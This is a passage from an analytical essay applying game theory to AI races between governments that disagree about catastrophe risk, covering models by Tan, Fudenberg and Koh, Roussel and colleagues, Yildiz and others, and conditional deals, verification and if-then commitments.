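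Dekel and colleagues also find an inconsistency in the idea of a Nash equilibrium with different priors. Suppose a person with no interest in the outcome, rather than nature, decides whether a catastrophe happens, with the same probabilities. That person is a player, so a Nash equilibrium requires A and B to agree about that person's strategy, and hence about p. It's hard to see why they should have to agree about p then but not when nature decides.

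Dekel and colleagues still think that some situations are better modelled without a common prior, and that players who reach an equilibrium by deliberation might sensibly hold different priors. But they doubt that deliberation would work when there are several equilibria, as there are at 30% and 25%.

Learning is probably an even weaker guide for an AI race than for most games, because the governments can't race hundreds of times and compare the results. The safest predictions for A and B are therefore those from repeated deletion.

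### Low probability or low stakes?

So far, each government has lost 100 points in a catastrophe. If the loss is L instead, the payoffs are 20 − pL for racing alone, −20 − pL for pausing alone, and −1.5pL if both race. The probability appears only when multiplied by the loss, so the earlier point about equal expected losses extends to the whole game. An estimate of 30% with a loss of 100 gives the same payoffs as an estimate of 5% with a loss of 600.

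Morris and Ui (2002), in *Best Response Equivalence*, call two games best-response equivalent if the players have the same best replies in both. The two versions of A meet this condition, so they have the same Nash equilibria, correlated equilibria and rationalizable actions. As long as beliefs are fixed and known, a theorist can replace different priors with a common prior and different stakes without changing any prediction about who races. Brandenburger, Dekel and Geanakoplos show that different priors can also be replaced with mistakes in processing information, and vice versa, without changing the players' decisions.

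Bets might separate the two versions of A. A contract that pays 10 points after a catastrophe is worth 3 points to a government that puts the chance of catastrophe at 30%, but only half a point to one that puts it at 5%. This assumes that a payment is worth as much after a catastrophe as before it. If the second government valued payments six times as much after a catastrophe, it would also offer 3 points. *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli, 2017) identifies this dependence of values on the state of the world as the main problem with inferring beliefs from choices.

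*Belief identification by proxy* (Tsakas 2025) proposes a way around the problem. The analyst adds a second question, the proxy, in which the government has no stake once it knows whether AI is dangerous. The analyst then learns what the government believes about the proxy in each case and uses this to infer its belief about the danger. For example, suppose the proxy is the result of a minor laboratory test, and everyone knows that 46% of such tests go badly. Suppose also that the government expects 60% to go badly if AI is dangerous and 40% if it is safe. Its probability of danger must then be 30%, since 0.3 × 60 + 0.7 × 40 = 46. A real government might not answer honestly, and it may have a stake in almost any test that affects its reputation.

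New evidence also separates the two versions of A. Suppose both see a bad test result with a likelihood ratio of 1.5:

| | Loss | Estimate before | Expected loss (pL) before | Estimate after | Expected loss (pL) after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **High probability** | 100 | 30% | 30 | 39% | 39 |
| **High stakes** | 600 | 5% | 30 | 7.3% | 44 |

A government pauses whatever its rival does if pL is above 40. Before the test, both versions of A would race against a B that puts the chance of catastrophe at 5% and the loss at 100. After it, B and the high-probability version of A still race, but the high-stakes version pauses. The same evidence affects the high-stakes version more because its estimate starts at 5%, and a low probability can rise by a larger factor than a high one.

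Lu (2019), in *Bayesian Identification*, proves that an analyst can separate beliefs from stakes by comparing the choices people make with less information and with more. The crucial assumption is that signals affect beliefs but not tastes, according to the abstract for a talk by Lu (*Bayesian Theory of State Dependent Utilities*, UC Irvine, 2016). That seems reasonable when the signal is a laboratory result, but less so when it is an accident that kills people, since a government might come to fear such losses more and also think them more likely.

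The distinction matters most to anyone who hopes evidence will persuade B to stop. B's expected loss is 5 points whether it puts the chance of catastrophe at 5% and the loss at 100, or the chance at 30% and the loss at about 17. Both versions of B race. Seven bad test results in a row, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, would raise the first version's estimate to 47%, and it would pause. No evidence of danger would stop the second version, because its loss from even a certain catastrophe would be less than the 20 points at stake in the race.

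## Would rivals who disagree about catastrophe race or hold back?

In the example game, a government wants to match its rival when its estimate of p, the chance of catastrophe if one side races, is between 20% and 40%. Some AI developers describe themselves in much the same way. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) report in *Racing to Ruin* that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was asked in January 2026 whether he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too, and he answered "I think so." Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed.

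When both sides are in this position, whether they race or pause can depend on what each believes about the other's estimate.

### Which side is more worried?

Izmalkov and Yildiz study two investors who are thinking about a joint project. Each gets θ if both invest, θ − 1 if it invests alone, and nothing if it stays out. If both know θ exactly, and it lies between 0 and 1, they could both invest or both stay out. But if each has only a slightly inaccurate reading of θ, repeated deletion of dominated strategies leaves a single outcome. An investor with a reading of x invests if

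x + q > 1,

where q is the probability it gives to the other investor's having a higher reading, and so being more optimistic about the project.

With a common prior, q must be 1/2 in this symmetric game. One investor must have the higher reading, and if a single probability distribution governs both readings, each investor is equally likely to have it. Without a common prior, both investors can believe that the other is probably less optimistic.

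Izmalkov and Yildiz do not discuss AI, but their reasoning can be adapted to the example game. The joint project is now a pause, and the side more optimistic about the pause is the side more worried about AI. So q is the probability a government assigns to its rival being the more worried of the two. Each government observes p with a small error.

1. A government with a reading above 40% pauses whatever its rival does.
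2. A government just below 40% gives a probability of q to its rival's having a higher reading, in which case the rival will almost certainly pause. At this level even a little confidence in the rival is enough, so the government pauses too.
3. The level above which governments are sure to pause has now fallen, and the same argument applies just below the new level. It stops working at the reading where a confidence of q is only just enough.
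4. A similar argument starts from the governments below 20%, which are sure to race, and works upwards. It stops at the same reading.

At that reading, a government gives its rival a 1 − q chance of racing, and racing and pausing are equally good:

20 − 100p + 50p(1 − q) = 0, or p = 0.4 / (1 + q).

| Chance that the rival is the more worried side (q) | Pause if p is above |
|---|---|
| 90% | 21% |
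| 50% | 27% |
| 10% | 36% |

Suppose two governments both put the chance of catastrophe at 30%. If q is 50%, they are above the cutoff, so both pause. If q is 10%, they are below it, so both race. They race in the second case because each thinks its rival is probably the less worried side, even though their own estimates of the risk are the same.

The rival doesn't have to be much less worried. Government A might think that B's reading is one point below its own nine times in ten and nine points above it one time in ten. A then expects the two readings to be equal on average, yet its q is 10%. Izmalkov and Yildiz show that q can take any value between 0 and 1 even if the readings are almost exact and it is common knowledge that they are unbiased.

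They also find that small differences in belief matter more as the readings become more accurate. Suppose each government thinks its rival's readings run one point too low, and the difference between the two readings follows a bell curve. Reducing the standard deviation from five points to half a point lowers q from 42% to 2% and raises the cutoff from 28% to 39%. So at a reading of 30%, better tests would turn a pause into a race, unless they also removed the suspicion of bias.

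Izmalkov and Yildiz cite laboratory experiments in which people joined the risky common project more readily than the theory predicts under a common prior, as if q were above 1/2. But those people had no history of rivalry. American and Chinese officials who each see the other country as the source of the problem probably have a q below 1/2.

### When the estimates themselves differ

These governments have nearly the same estimate of p. The method can be extended to governments that interpret the same evidence differently, though Izmalkov and Yildiz don't do this. If A estimates p at 30% whenever B estimates it at 25%, A should pause when it is at least 33% sure that B will (0.4/0.30 − 1), and B should pause when it is at least 60% sure that A will (0.4/0.25 − 1).

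If the governments have a common prior about the small errors in their readings, then at the point where both are about to switch, their confidence in each other must add up to 100%. This is for the same reason that q had to be 1/2. Here they need only 93% between them, so both pause. The general condition for a pause is

(0.4/p_A − 1) + (0.4/p_B − 1) < 1, which simplifies to 1/p_A + 1/p_B < 7.5.

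So if A's estimate is 30%, B's must be above 24% for both to pause. A wider gap makes a pause less likely even if the average stays the same. Two governments that both estimate 27% would pause, but if one estimates 33% and the other 21%, both would race. The government at 21% needs to be about 90% sure that its rival will pause before it will pause itself, and its rival's greater worry doesn't fully make up for this.

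The condition applies only when both estimates are in the middle range.

### A rival that might never stop

In *Racing to Ruin*, two firms push a technology forward until they choose to stop for good. Fudenberg and Koh say the model might also apply to the United States and China. Both firms know how the risk grows as the technology advances, so they share the same estimate of the danger. But each is unsure whether its rival is rational or a "crazy type" that never stops.

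With different priors, a rival that never stops need not be crazy. Government B at 5% always races in the example game, and it is perfectly rational. A's trust in B, in the sense of this model, could therefore be A's probability that B's estimate is high enough for B to consider stopping. (Fudenberg and Koh do not interpret it this way.)

The outcome depends on trust, meaning how likely each firm thinks it is that its rival is rational. When trust is low, every equilibrium is a race that ends in disaster. When it is intermediate, the firms might race or might stop at once. When it is high, two rational firms are unlikely to race forever. In the paper's numerical example, if a firm takes two periods on average to notice that its rival has stopped, the formulas put the boundaries between these levels at about 9% and 17%. They are this low because the example assumes a technology so dangerous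 that disaster is expected after about one period of racing. If the danger were smaller, the firms would need more trust.

Faster monitoring doesn't always help. When trust is about 8%, the firms can still agree to stop together if the average monitoring delay is more than 2.3 periods. If the delay is shorter, each would rather keep going until it sees the other stop, so neither stops. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when the delay falls below about 0.6 periods.

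### Does joining the race add to the danger?

In the example game, a second racer makes catastrophe 50% more likely. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) assumes instead that the danger comes only from whoever deploys the technology first, which leads to a much bleaker conclusion.

In Tan's model, the first to deploy pays a cost I for a technology worth V. With probability π the technology is safe, and the other side gets a share S of its value. Otherwise each side loses D. The leader and the follower therefore expect

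L = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I,

F = SπV − (1 − π)D.

A player wants to go first once L exceeds F. The term (1 − π)D appears in both lines and cancels, so the threshold is

V = I / ((1 − 2S)π).

The size of the catastrophe has no effect on how valuable the technology must be before players want to go first. If the cost is 10, the chance of success is 70%, the loss from a catastrophe is 100 and the follower gets nothing, players want to go first once the technology is worth 14.3. Yet the leader's expected payoff is negative until it is worth 57. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". If the loss were 1,000, the first threshold would still be 14.3, but the second would rise to 443.

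Tan's argument depends on the rival being certain to deploy if you don't. At a value of 30, the leader expects −19 and the follower −30, but both would get 0 if neither deployed. Tan acknowledges that the model starts with the race already under way. In a RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, by contrast, players first choose whether to race, and a large enough loss makes restraint stable. Tan has therefore shown that a shared loss doesn't affect who deploys first, but not that it can't prevent deployment.

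Tan's basic model also gives both sides the same π, but it is simple to extend it to separate estimates. If the follower gets nothing, each side's threshold is I divided by its own probability of success. With I = 10, A, which puts the chance of catastrophe at 30%, wants to go first once the value reaches 10/0.70, or 14.3. B, which puts it at 5%, wants to go first at 10/0.95, or 10.5. The more optimistic side therefore moves first. If B knows A's threshold, though, it could wait until the value has nearly reached 14.3 and use the time for safety work.

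Tan does allow a player to think itself the safer developer. If its own chance of success is π_self and its rival's is π_rival, then with nothing for the follower

L − F = π_self V − I + D(π_self − π_rival),

and the threshold becomes

V = (I − D(π_self − π_rival)) / π_self.

Tan calls the term D(π_self − π_rival) the "saviour premium". The loss no longer cancels out, and a larger loss makes the player deploy sooner. If A gives itself a 70% chance of success and B a 65% chance, A's threshold falls from 14.3 to 7.1. If A gives B only 60%, the threshold falls to zero. If B still thinks both would succeed 95% of the time, A would now go first even though it is more worried than B. So the prediction that the optimist goes first holds only if neither side thinks itself much safer than the other.

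Tan concludes that a "warning shot", a serious but survivable AI disaster, wouldn't slow the race and might speed it up. That seems right if the accident happens in the rival's laboratory or only shows how bad a disaster could be. But an accident in a government's own laboratory might convince it that its rival is the safer developer, which would give it a reason to wait.

The same cancellation appears in the example game if the risk is p whether one government races or both do. If A estimates p at 50% and B estimates it at 5%, B races. A pauses under the original rules, but under the new rule it expects −50 from racing and −70 from pausing, so it races too. A will not hold back alone at any estimate unless a second racer raises the risk by more than a quarter.

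Neither assumption seems right for every case. A second project creates another system that could escape control, and it may frighten the leading country into taking less care over safety. But if the danger comes mainly from the world's most advanced system, a country well behind adds little danger by racing, so a worried government there has less reason to stop than a worried government in the lead.

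### Keeping pace with safety

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) also ties the danger to the most advanced system, but it lets both firms slow down and speed up again. Safety research advances at a constant rate g, measured as a fraction of the top speed of AI development. The firms are safe as long as neither gets ahead of safety research. Once one does, a disaster can end both firms' profits, and the chance of this rises the further ahead the leading firm gets. A firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a rate β.

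The outcome depends on the effective hazard, which is the constant rate of disaster that would make racing exactly as valuable as it is with the true, changing rate:

| Effective hazard | What the firms can do in equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Race only |
| Between the two cutoffs | Race, or keep pace with safety |
| Above (1 − g)α | Keep pace with safety only |

The first cutoff for the danger is the extra growth the firms get from racing together, (1 − g)(α − β). The second is higher because a firm that slows down while its rival races gives up growth at the full rate α. If α is 2, β is 1 and safety advances at half of top speed, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If safety advances at 90% of top speed, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2, because the firms lose very little by waiting for it. A greater danger therefore encourages restraint in this model, whereas in Tan's it either has no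 effect or discourages restraint.

In the paper's model, both firms know the same hazard. If we go beyond the paper and assume that each firm is certain of its own estimate of the hazard, both estimates must be above the first cutoff for the firms to keep pace with safety indefinitely. A firm with an estimate below the cutoff can do better by racing whatever its rival does, so one such firm is enough to prevent lasting restraint.

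If the worried firm is level with a rival that always races, it can't make the frontier any safer by slowing down, so it races too, however great it thinks the danger is. It has a reason to slow down only while it is ahead.

### How bad would a catastrophe have to be?

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, argue that a moratorium on superintelligence could be in each country's own interest. They model two states that each choose between racing and pausing. A state that pauses still develops AI, but slowly and with maximum safety, so it might yet win. The risk depends only on the winner's choice. If the winner raced, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe, and if it paused, there is none. A safe victory is worth 1, a safe defeat is worth 1 − W, and a catastrophe costs both sides C. State i's expected payoff is

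P(i wins) × [s_i − (1 − s_i)C] + P(j wins) × [s_j(1 − W) − (1 − s_j)C],

where s is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races.

For two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all race (W = 1) whose result depends heavily on capability, the paper's formulas give cutoffs of 1.6 and 8.9 for C. Below 1.6, both states race, which the authors call Preemption. Between the cutoffs, each wants to match the other, as in the middle range of the example game, which they call Trust. Above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does, which they call Safe Harmony. The fourth world, Subversion, requires one state to have a clear lead. The leader pauses and the laggard races. For example, if the leader would win 88% of the time when both chose the same policy, Subversion occurs when C is between 1.4 and 3.6.

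Roussel and colleagues leave different beliefs about the cost to future work, and they give both states the same 15% risk. But each state's best choice depends only on its own figures, so separate risks can go straight into the payoffs, with the speed gained by racing left as it was. The results for equally capable states are:

| Cost of catastrophe (C) | Both put the risk at 15% | A says 30%, B says 5% |
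|---|---|---|
| 2 | Both race or both pause | Both race |
| 5 | Both race or both pause | Only B races |
| 10 | Both pause | Both pause |

If a catastrophe means a loss of 5, a moratorium is possible when both states put the risk at 15%, but not when one puts it at 30% and the other at 5%. The separate estimates average 17.5%, slightly more than 15%, so the disagreement itself prevents the moratorium. It also produces something like Subversion between states of equal ability. If the loss is 10, disagreement does no harm, because even a 5% risk of so large a loss is enough to make B pause if A does.

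Roussel and colleagues think a moratorium may be closer than people assume, because concern about losing control of AI has grown since 2023. Much of their evidence consists of American polls, statements by researchers and new safety institutes in countries friendly to the United States. It doesn't show that concern has grown equally in Washington and Beijing. If only one side becomes more worried, it will probably stop while the other continues.

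### When capabilities are secret

Governments may also be unsure how far ahead their rivals are. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) compares races in which each state knows both sides' capabilities, only its own, or neither. Each state chooses how much performance to give up for safety, and the winner's choice sets the chance of a disaster that hits both equally.

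Revealing capabilities can reduce the danger if two states turn out to be far apart, because they have less reason to compete, but it can increase the danger if they turn out to be close, because they will cut corners to get ahead. Which effect is stronger depends on how decisive the race is, meaning how much a small lead improves the chance of winning. In the paper's numerical example, where capabilities run from 0 to 1.44, revealing them increases the danger overall once a performance lead of 0.1 gives about a 65% chance of winning.

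The paper illustrates this with the Cold War missile race. In 1957 the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles, and the United States built its own quickly. By 1961 the United States had 40 and had learned that the Soviet Union had only four. This fits the idea that a state which thinks it is behind will take more risks. But even after learning that it was ahead, the United States kept building and had more than 1,000 by 1965, so fear of losing can't be the whole explanation.

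The states in this model draw their capabilities from a distribution that both know, so they have a common prior. They also agree on how much danger a given cut in safety creates. In the limiting case where the better performer always wins and capabilities are public, the second assumption is easy to relax. Let Δ be the leader's advantage and η the amount a state loses if its rival wins safely. The leader chooses the highest level of safety at which the laggard still won't try to overtake, which in the paper is

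s = Δ/η,

up to a maximum of 1. Now let the laggard believe that any cut in safety creates only a fraction θ of the danger the leader sees in it. Overtaking then looks less risky to the laggard, and the leader's safety level becomes

s = Δ/η + 1 − 1/θ,

as long as this is at least Δ. (The leader never has to go below Δ, since at that level the laggard couldn't overtake even by abandoning safety altogether.) With an advantage of 0.3 and η at 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 60% if the two agree. If the laggard thinks the danger is only 80% as great, the leader chooses 35%, and by its own estimate the chance of disaster rises from 40% to 65%. The leader's own view of the danger doesn't appear in the formula, so in a decisive race a worried leader has to behave almost as recklessly as its less worried rival would like.

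Other models also give different results on openness. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a delay before rivals can see each other's latest systems makes restraint harder, because a firm can build a lead before anyone responds. But at very high levels of danger, the firms can keep pace with safety regardless of the delay. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, if the rivals are only moderately hostile or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard doesn't deploy a risky technology unless it catches up. The case for revealing capabilities therefore depends on how hostile the rivals are, how close they are in capability and how much a small lead is worth.

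### What doesn't depend on the model

The models differ most in where they put the risk, and each of them keeps some part of the estimate common to both sides:

| | What creates the risk | What both sides agree on |
|---|---|---|
| **Example game** | Each side that races | Only the size of the loss |
| **Tan** | The first deployment | The size of the loss and, in the basic version, its probability |
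| **Fudenberg and Koh** | The most advanced system | The hazard |
| **Roussel and colleagues** | The winner's choice to race | The 15% risk and the size of the loss |
| **Emery-Xu and colleagues** | The winner's cuts in safety | The danger of each cut |

Despite these differences, a government that thinks the expected loss from a catastrophe is small compared with the prize will race, whatever its rival fears, in the example game and in the models of Tan, of Fudenberg and Koh, and of Roussel and colleagues. If A's estimate is 30% and B's is 5%, B is therefore likely to race unless it thinks a catastrophe would be many times worse than victory would be good. A's choice is much less certain. It races in the example game and when it is level with B in Fudenberg and Koh's model, but it can hold back alone in the moratorium model.

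When each government would hold back if the other did, the outcome can depend on their beliefs about each other as well as on the danger. This middle range exists in the example game, in both of Fudenberg and Koh's papers, and in the moratorium model.

A government's belief that it is the more responsible side does harm in two quite different models. It lowers q in the game adapted from Izmalkov and Yildiz, and it creates the saviour premium in Tan's model. Both governments can sincerely hold this belief, and each can cite its worry about AI as a reason to race.

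## Can rivals who keep disagreeing still reach an agreement?

Governments that disagree about the danger of AI can still prefer the same agreement. In the example game, Governments A and B both race when they estimate the risk of catastrophe at 30% and 5%, but even B would do better if both paused. Someone would have to enforce the pause, because B would do better still by racing while A paused.

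Rivals would also have to settle the terms, such as whether the leading side keeps its lead. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China won't accept a slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place. The terms each side will accept today depend on how strong a position it expects to have later, and rivals may disagree about that too.

### Optimism alone need not delay a deal

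Yildiz, in *Bargaining Without a Common Prior* (2003), shows that two sides often have reason to settle now even if each expects to be in the stronger position next year. In the model, two players divide a dollar that loses value in every round without a deal. One player makes an offer each round, and a player's bargaining power is its chance of being the one who makes it. The players have different priors about who will make the offers, and each knows what the other believes.

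Suppose two players have two rounds to divide a dollar, the dollar keeps 70% of its value in the second round, and each player is sure of making the last offer. Whoever makes the last offer can take everything, because a refusal leaves both with nothing. Each player therefore expects 70 cents from waiting and wants at least that much now. One dollar can't meet both demands, so they wait.

Now suppose there are four rounds, the dollar loses 30% of its value each time, and each player is always sure of making all the remaining offers. Work backwards from the end:

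1. In round 4, whoever makes the offer takes everything.
2. In round 3, each expects to take everything in the next round, so they can't agree.
3. In round 2, each knows that round 3 will fail. The whole dollar two rounds later is worth 49% of the dollar now, so the player making the offer gives the other 49% and keeps 51%.
4. In round 1, each expects to get that 51%, which is worth only 36 cents after the 30% loss. Together they want about 71 cents, so they agree immediately.

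Each player is as optimistic as before, but each also knows that its rival will remain optimistic and demand a lot, so it has little to gain from making the next offer. Yildiz proves that two players agree at once if they know they will both stay optimistic for long enough. Ali (2006) showed that even lasting optimism can cause some delay when there are more than two parties. This may matter for an agreement among many parties, such as the proposed Manchester Compact.

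The theorem is about parties who are optimistic about their share of a future deal. A government that expects to win the AI race may not want a deal at all, and Yildiz accepts that a party might hold out for this kind of alternative to a deal, no matter how stubborn its rival is.

### Waiting for the next incident

The theorem also assumes that nobody's beliefs change much during the talks. Yildiz drops this assumption in *Waiting to Persuade* (2004) and finds a different reason for delay. If A believes that AI is dangerous, A should expect events to show it and make B easier to deal with. B expects events to persuade A, so both have a reason to wait.

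Suppose a joint pause would create 100 points of benefit for two governments, A and B, to divide. If a serious AI incident happens before next year's talks, B will become more worried and accept terms that give A 80. If the year is quiet, A will relax and B will get 80. Waiting for the talks wastes a tenth of the benefit. A puts the chance of an incident at 70%, and B puts it at 20%.

A expects 0.9 × (0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 20), or 55.8 points, from waiting. B expects 0.9 × (0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 20), or 61.2. To agree now, they would need a total of at least 117 points, but there are only 100, so they wait.

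Now suppose they have already seen so many incidents and quiet years that one more would shift the split only to 55–45. A expects 46.8 from waiting and B expects 47.7. These add up to less than 100, so they can agree now. They still disagree as much about the chance of an incident, but neither expects the other to learn much from one.

Yildiz's model gives the same result. If each player's initial belief is as firm as if it rested on n earlier rounds, the gap between their beliefs after t rounds is

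D / (t + n),

where D/n is the initial gap. Suppose one player expects to make 60% of the offers, the other thinks the first will make 20%, each belief is as firm as five rounds of experience, and the dollar loses 1% of its value each round. Yildiz's formulas then put the agreement after seven or eight rounds, when the beliefs are still about 16 percentage points apart. The gap would be too small to cause any delay by itself only after 193 rounds. If the initial beliefs were as firm as 50 rounds of experience, the players would agree immediately. If the dollar lost only 0.1% a round, they would wait 38 or 39 rounds. Both know the date from the start, but they can't agree sooner, because they disagree about what will happen before then.

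*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) suggests that if the United States and China both became convinced that building more powerful AI was imminently risky, all sides might want to slow down. A government that expects the next incident to convince its rival could therefore think it sensible to hold out for a better deal. But it should first ask whether the last incident convinced anyone. The agent incidents of 2026 supported both alarmed and calm readings, and if another incident would do the same, waiting for it would waste time.

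Waiting for evidence about AI is also risky because the next incident could be the catastrophe. The more worried government should be less willing to wait, so its rival can probably get better terms by delaying. The rival also has a reason to look impossible to persuade. Yildiz expects that players who can't see each other's beliefs would try to build a reputation for being optimistic and firm.

### Can mutual optimism start a conflict?

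Talks can also end in an attack, and a common explanation for war is that both sides expect to win. Fey and Ramsay, in *Mutual Optimism and War* (2007), argue that such optimism can't lead to war between rational countries with a common prior if either country can always choose a settlement instead.

A dice game illustrates the argument. Two players each roll a die in private and then decide whether to play. If both agree, the higher number wins a point from the other player, and each pays a small fee. Nobody with a 3 or less would play, so a player with a 4, though above average, can at best tie with a rival who agrees. Players with a 4 therefore refuse, which means a player with a 5 can at best tie and refuses as well. A player with a 6 could then only tie with another 6 and would still pay the fee, so nobody plays.

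The general proof uses the same averaging as Aumann's theorem. Take all the states in which war happens. Across them, let p₁ and p₂ be the countries' average chances of winning, r₁ and r₂ their average shares of a settlement, and c₁ and c₂ their average costs of fighting. Both countries choose war only if

p₁ + p₂ ≥ r₁ + r₂ + c₁ + c₂.

Under a common prior, the two chances, p₁ and p₂, add up to one, and so do the two shares. The inequality would then require one to be at least one plus the costs, which is impossible. The proof still works if leaders ignore some unpleasant information. It fails if the countries have different priors, because p₁ and p₂ can then add up to more than one. Fey and Ramsay prefer to attribute such cases to errors in processing information. They argue, as they did in their dispute with Smith and Stam, that different priors explain nothing.

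Slantchev and Tarar, in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* (2011), reply that no country can impose peace on a rival that would rather fight. Suppose two countries are equally likely to win a war, and war would do each of them damage worth a quarter of what is at stake. War is then worth 25% of the stakes to each. If the settlement gives one country 80% and the other 20%, the second would rather fight. Yet in Fey and Ramsay's model, the first country can guarantee peace by choosing to negotiate, without offering more. Slantchev and Tarar argue that Fey and Ramsay's result comes from this assumption and has nothing to do with optimism.

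In their own model, one country makes a final offer without knowing how strong its rival is. Suppose they are dividing 100 points, the winner of a war takes them all, and each side loses 10 points by fighting. A strong rival would win 75% of the time and a weak one 25%, so a strong rival accepts at least 65 points and a weak one at least 15. Offering 65 guarantees peace and leaves the first country 35. Offering 15 leaves it 85 if the rival is weak, but leads to a war worth only 15 on average if the rival is strong. The lower offer is better on average if the chance of facing a strong rival is below about 71%. War can therefore start even when both sides share a common prior, because one side may make the low offer to a rival that turns out to be strong.

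Fey and Ramsay answer that a country with a hotline would call back with a better offer once its rival refused. Slantchev and Tarar point out that if a call could always prevent war, the caller would never have to concede anything. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). Such a line would let one government make a last offer, but it couldn't stop the other from attacking.

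Sabotage of a rival's AI projects seems closer to Slantchev and Tarar's model, because one government can do it alone. Suppose A puts the chance of catastrophe at 50% and B puts it at 5%, so that B races alone. A expects to lose 70 points from the race, and B expects to gain 15. If A sabotages B's projects, each would lose 10 points to damage and retaliation. A thinks the sabotage has an 80% chance of stopping B, while B puts that chance at 20%. So if A attacks, A expects to lose 24 points overall and B expects to gain 2.

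If A and B could enforce a deal, A would give B up to 24 points to pause, and B would accept anything above 2. They can avoid sabotage even though they disagree about whether it would work, because A fears B's project far more than B values it. But if A doesn't know B's minimum, it may offer 1 point and attack when B refuses.

### A deal that depends on a warning sign

Governments that disagree about how likely the next incident is could also make the deal's terms depend on whether it happens. In the earlier example, they could start the joint pause now and agree that A gets 80 of the 100 points if a serious incident happens within the year, and 20 if it doesn't. A then expects 62 points instead of 55.8 from waiting, and B expects 68 instead of 61.2. Yıldız shows more generally, in *Bargaining over Risky Assets*, that if the parties can write every efficient contract throughout the talks,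 immediate agreement is always an equilibrium, however optimistic they are.

In that example the pause benefits both governments, and the incident only determines how they divide the benefit. A deal can also be attractive purely because the governments disagree. Suppose they choose a warning sign and a deadline, and agree that B will pause if the sign appears in time and that A will otherwise make a concession, such as easing export controls on AI chips.

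| | Effect on A | Effect on B |
|---|---|---|
| **Sign appears and B pauses** | +20 | −20 |
| **No sign and A makes a concession** | −5 | +5 |

A gives the sign a 60% chance of appearing, and B gives it 10%. A expects 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 5, a gain of 10. B expects 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 20, a gain of 2.5. If both gave the sign the same probability q, A would expect 25q − 5 and B would expect 5 − 25q, so one could expect to gain only if the other expected to lose. Both expect to gain only if A's estimate is above 20% and B's is below it. The governments can share the gains more evenly by having A concede 10 instead of 5 if the sign doesn't appear, in which case A expects 8 and B expects 7.

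This agreement is a bet, so the no-bet theorem applies. If B's 10% estimate came from secret tests, A should wonder why B was so willing to sign.

The deal also works only if the two sides disagree about how likely the sign is, and people who disagree about catastrophe may disagree much less about what happens before it. Yael and Blake, the pair from the 2023 forecasting collaboration, had odds of catastrophe that differed by a factor of about 150, but Yael put the chance of a "yes" from METR at 31.5% and Blake put it at 15%. If that "yes" were the sign, the original deal would still benefit both of them, but Yael would expect to gain only about 3 points and Blake about 1.

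### What the deal needs to survive

The governments need a sign they can both check. "A serious incident" is too vague, because they could argue for years about whether one had happened. The result of a specified test run by an independent group would be better.

A can tolerate a higher rate of cheating than B can. If B could hide signs, A would still gain from the deal as long as B hid fewer than two thirds of them. But if A could fake signs, B would lose from the deal once A did so in more than 11% of the cases where none had appeared. So B should be especially wary of any sign that comes from A's own laboratories.

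*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) considers a related arrangement that starts with limits, and lists an absence of AI incidents as one possible reason to lift them. A government less worried about catastrophe might accept such limits because it expects them to be brief. It would also have a strong reason to hide its own incidents.

Even if both accept that the sign has appeared, A has to be able to check that B pauses. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that states might cooperate only if they can verify each other's compliance. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that a state might spend billions of dollars to evade the checks. It recommends checks that would make cheating far more expensive, for example by making a forbidden training run take more than 100 times as long.

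B might also refuse to pause. The history of arms control gives some reason to worry about this. The 1991 START treaty, which reduced American and Soviet nuclear forces, let either side withdraw with six months' notice if extraordinary events had jeopardized its supreme interests. A government that had just lost a bet about AI could easily claim that such events had occurred. Russia suspended its participation in a later treaty, New START, before the treaty expired, and accused the United States of breaking it.

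One remedy is to choose a sign that would change B's mind. Suppose both governments agree beforehand that the sign is nine times as likely to appear if AI is heading for catastrophe as if it isn't. Seeing it would raise B's estimate of catastrophe from 5% to 32%. In the example game, a government at 32% does better by pausing when its rival pauses, so B would have its own reason to keep to a joint pause. But B might then have paused without the deal, and A would have promised a concession for nothing. If B instead takes the sign as proof that its safeguards work, it will be no more worried and will want to escape the deal.

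Smaller steps would also reduce the temptation to cheat. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) includes a plan that starts with communication channels and advance notice of large training runs, and moves to verified limits later. A government that broke an early promise would gain little and put later promises at risk.

The deal can't rely on a payment after the catastrophe, because nobody could collect after human extinction. It has to depend on something that happens earlier, unless B is willing to pay first. For example, B could pause now, so that B would lose 20 and A would gain 20, and A could promise to repay 25 in ten years if there has been no catastrophe. If A puts the chance of catastrophe in those ten years at 30% and B puts it at 5%, A expects to gain 2.5 and B expects to gain 3.75, ignoring the delay. But B has to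 trust A to repay long after A has benefited from the pause.

### If-then commitments in 2026

Some AI companies have made promises that look similar, to take certain precautions or stop if a model reaches a certain level of ability. Anthropic published the first such framework in 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks.

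Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. The version in force since July (Anthropic, 2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it can't commit to the second part on its own. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

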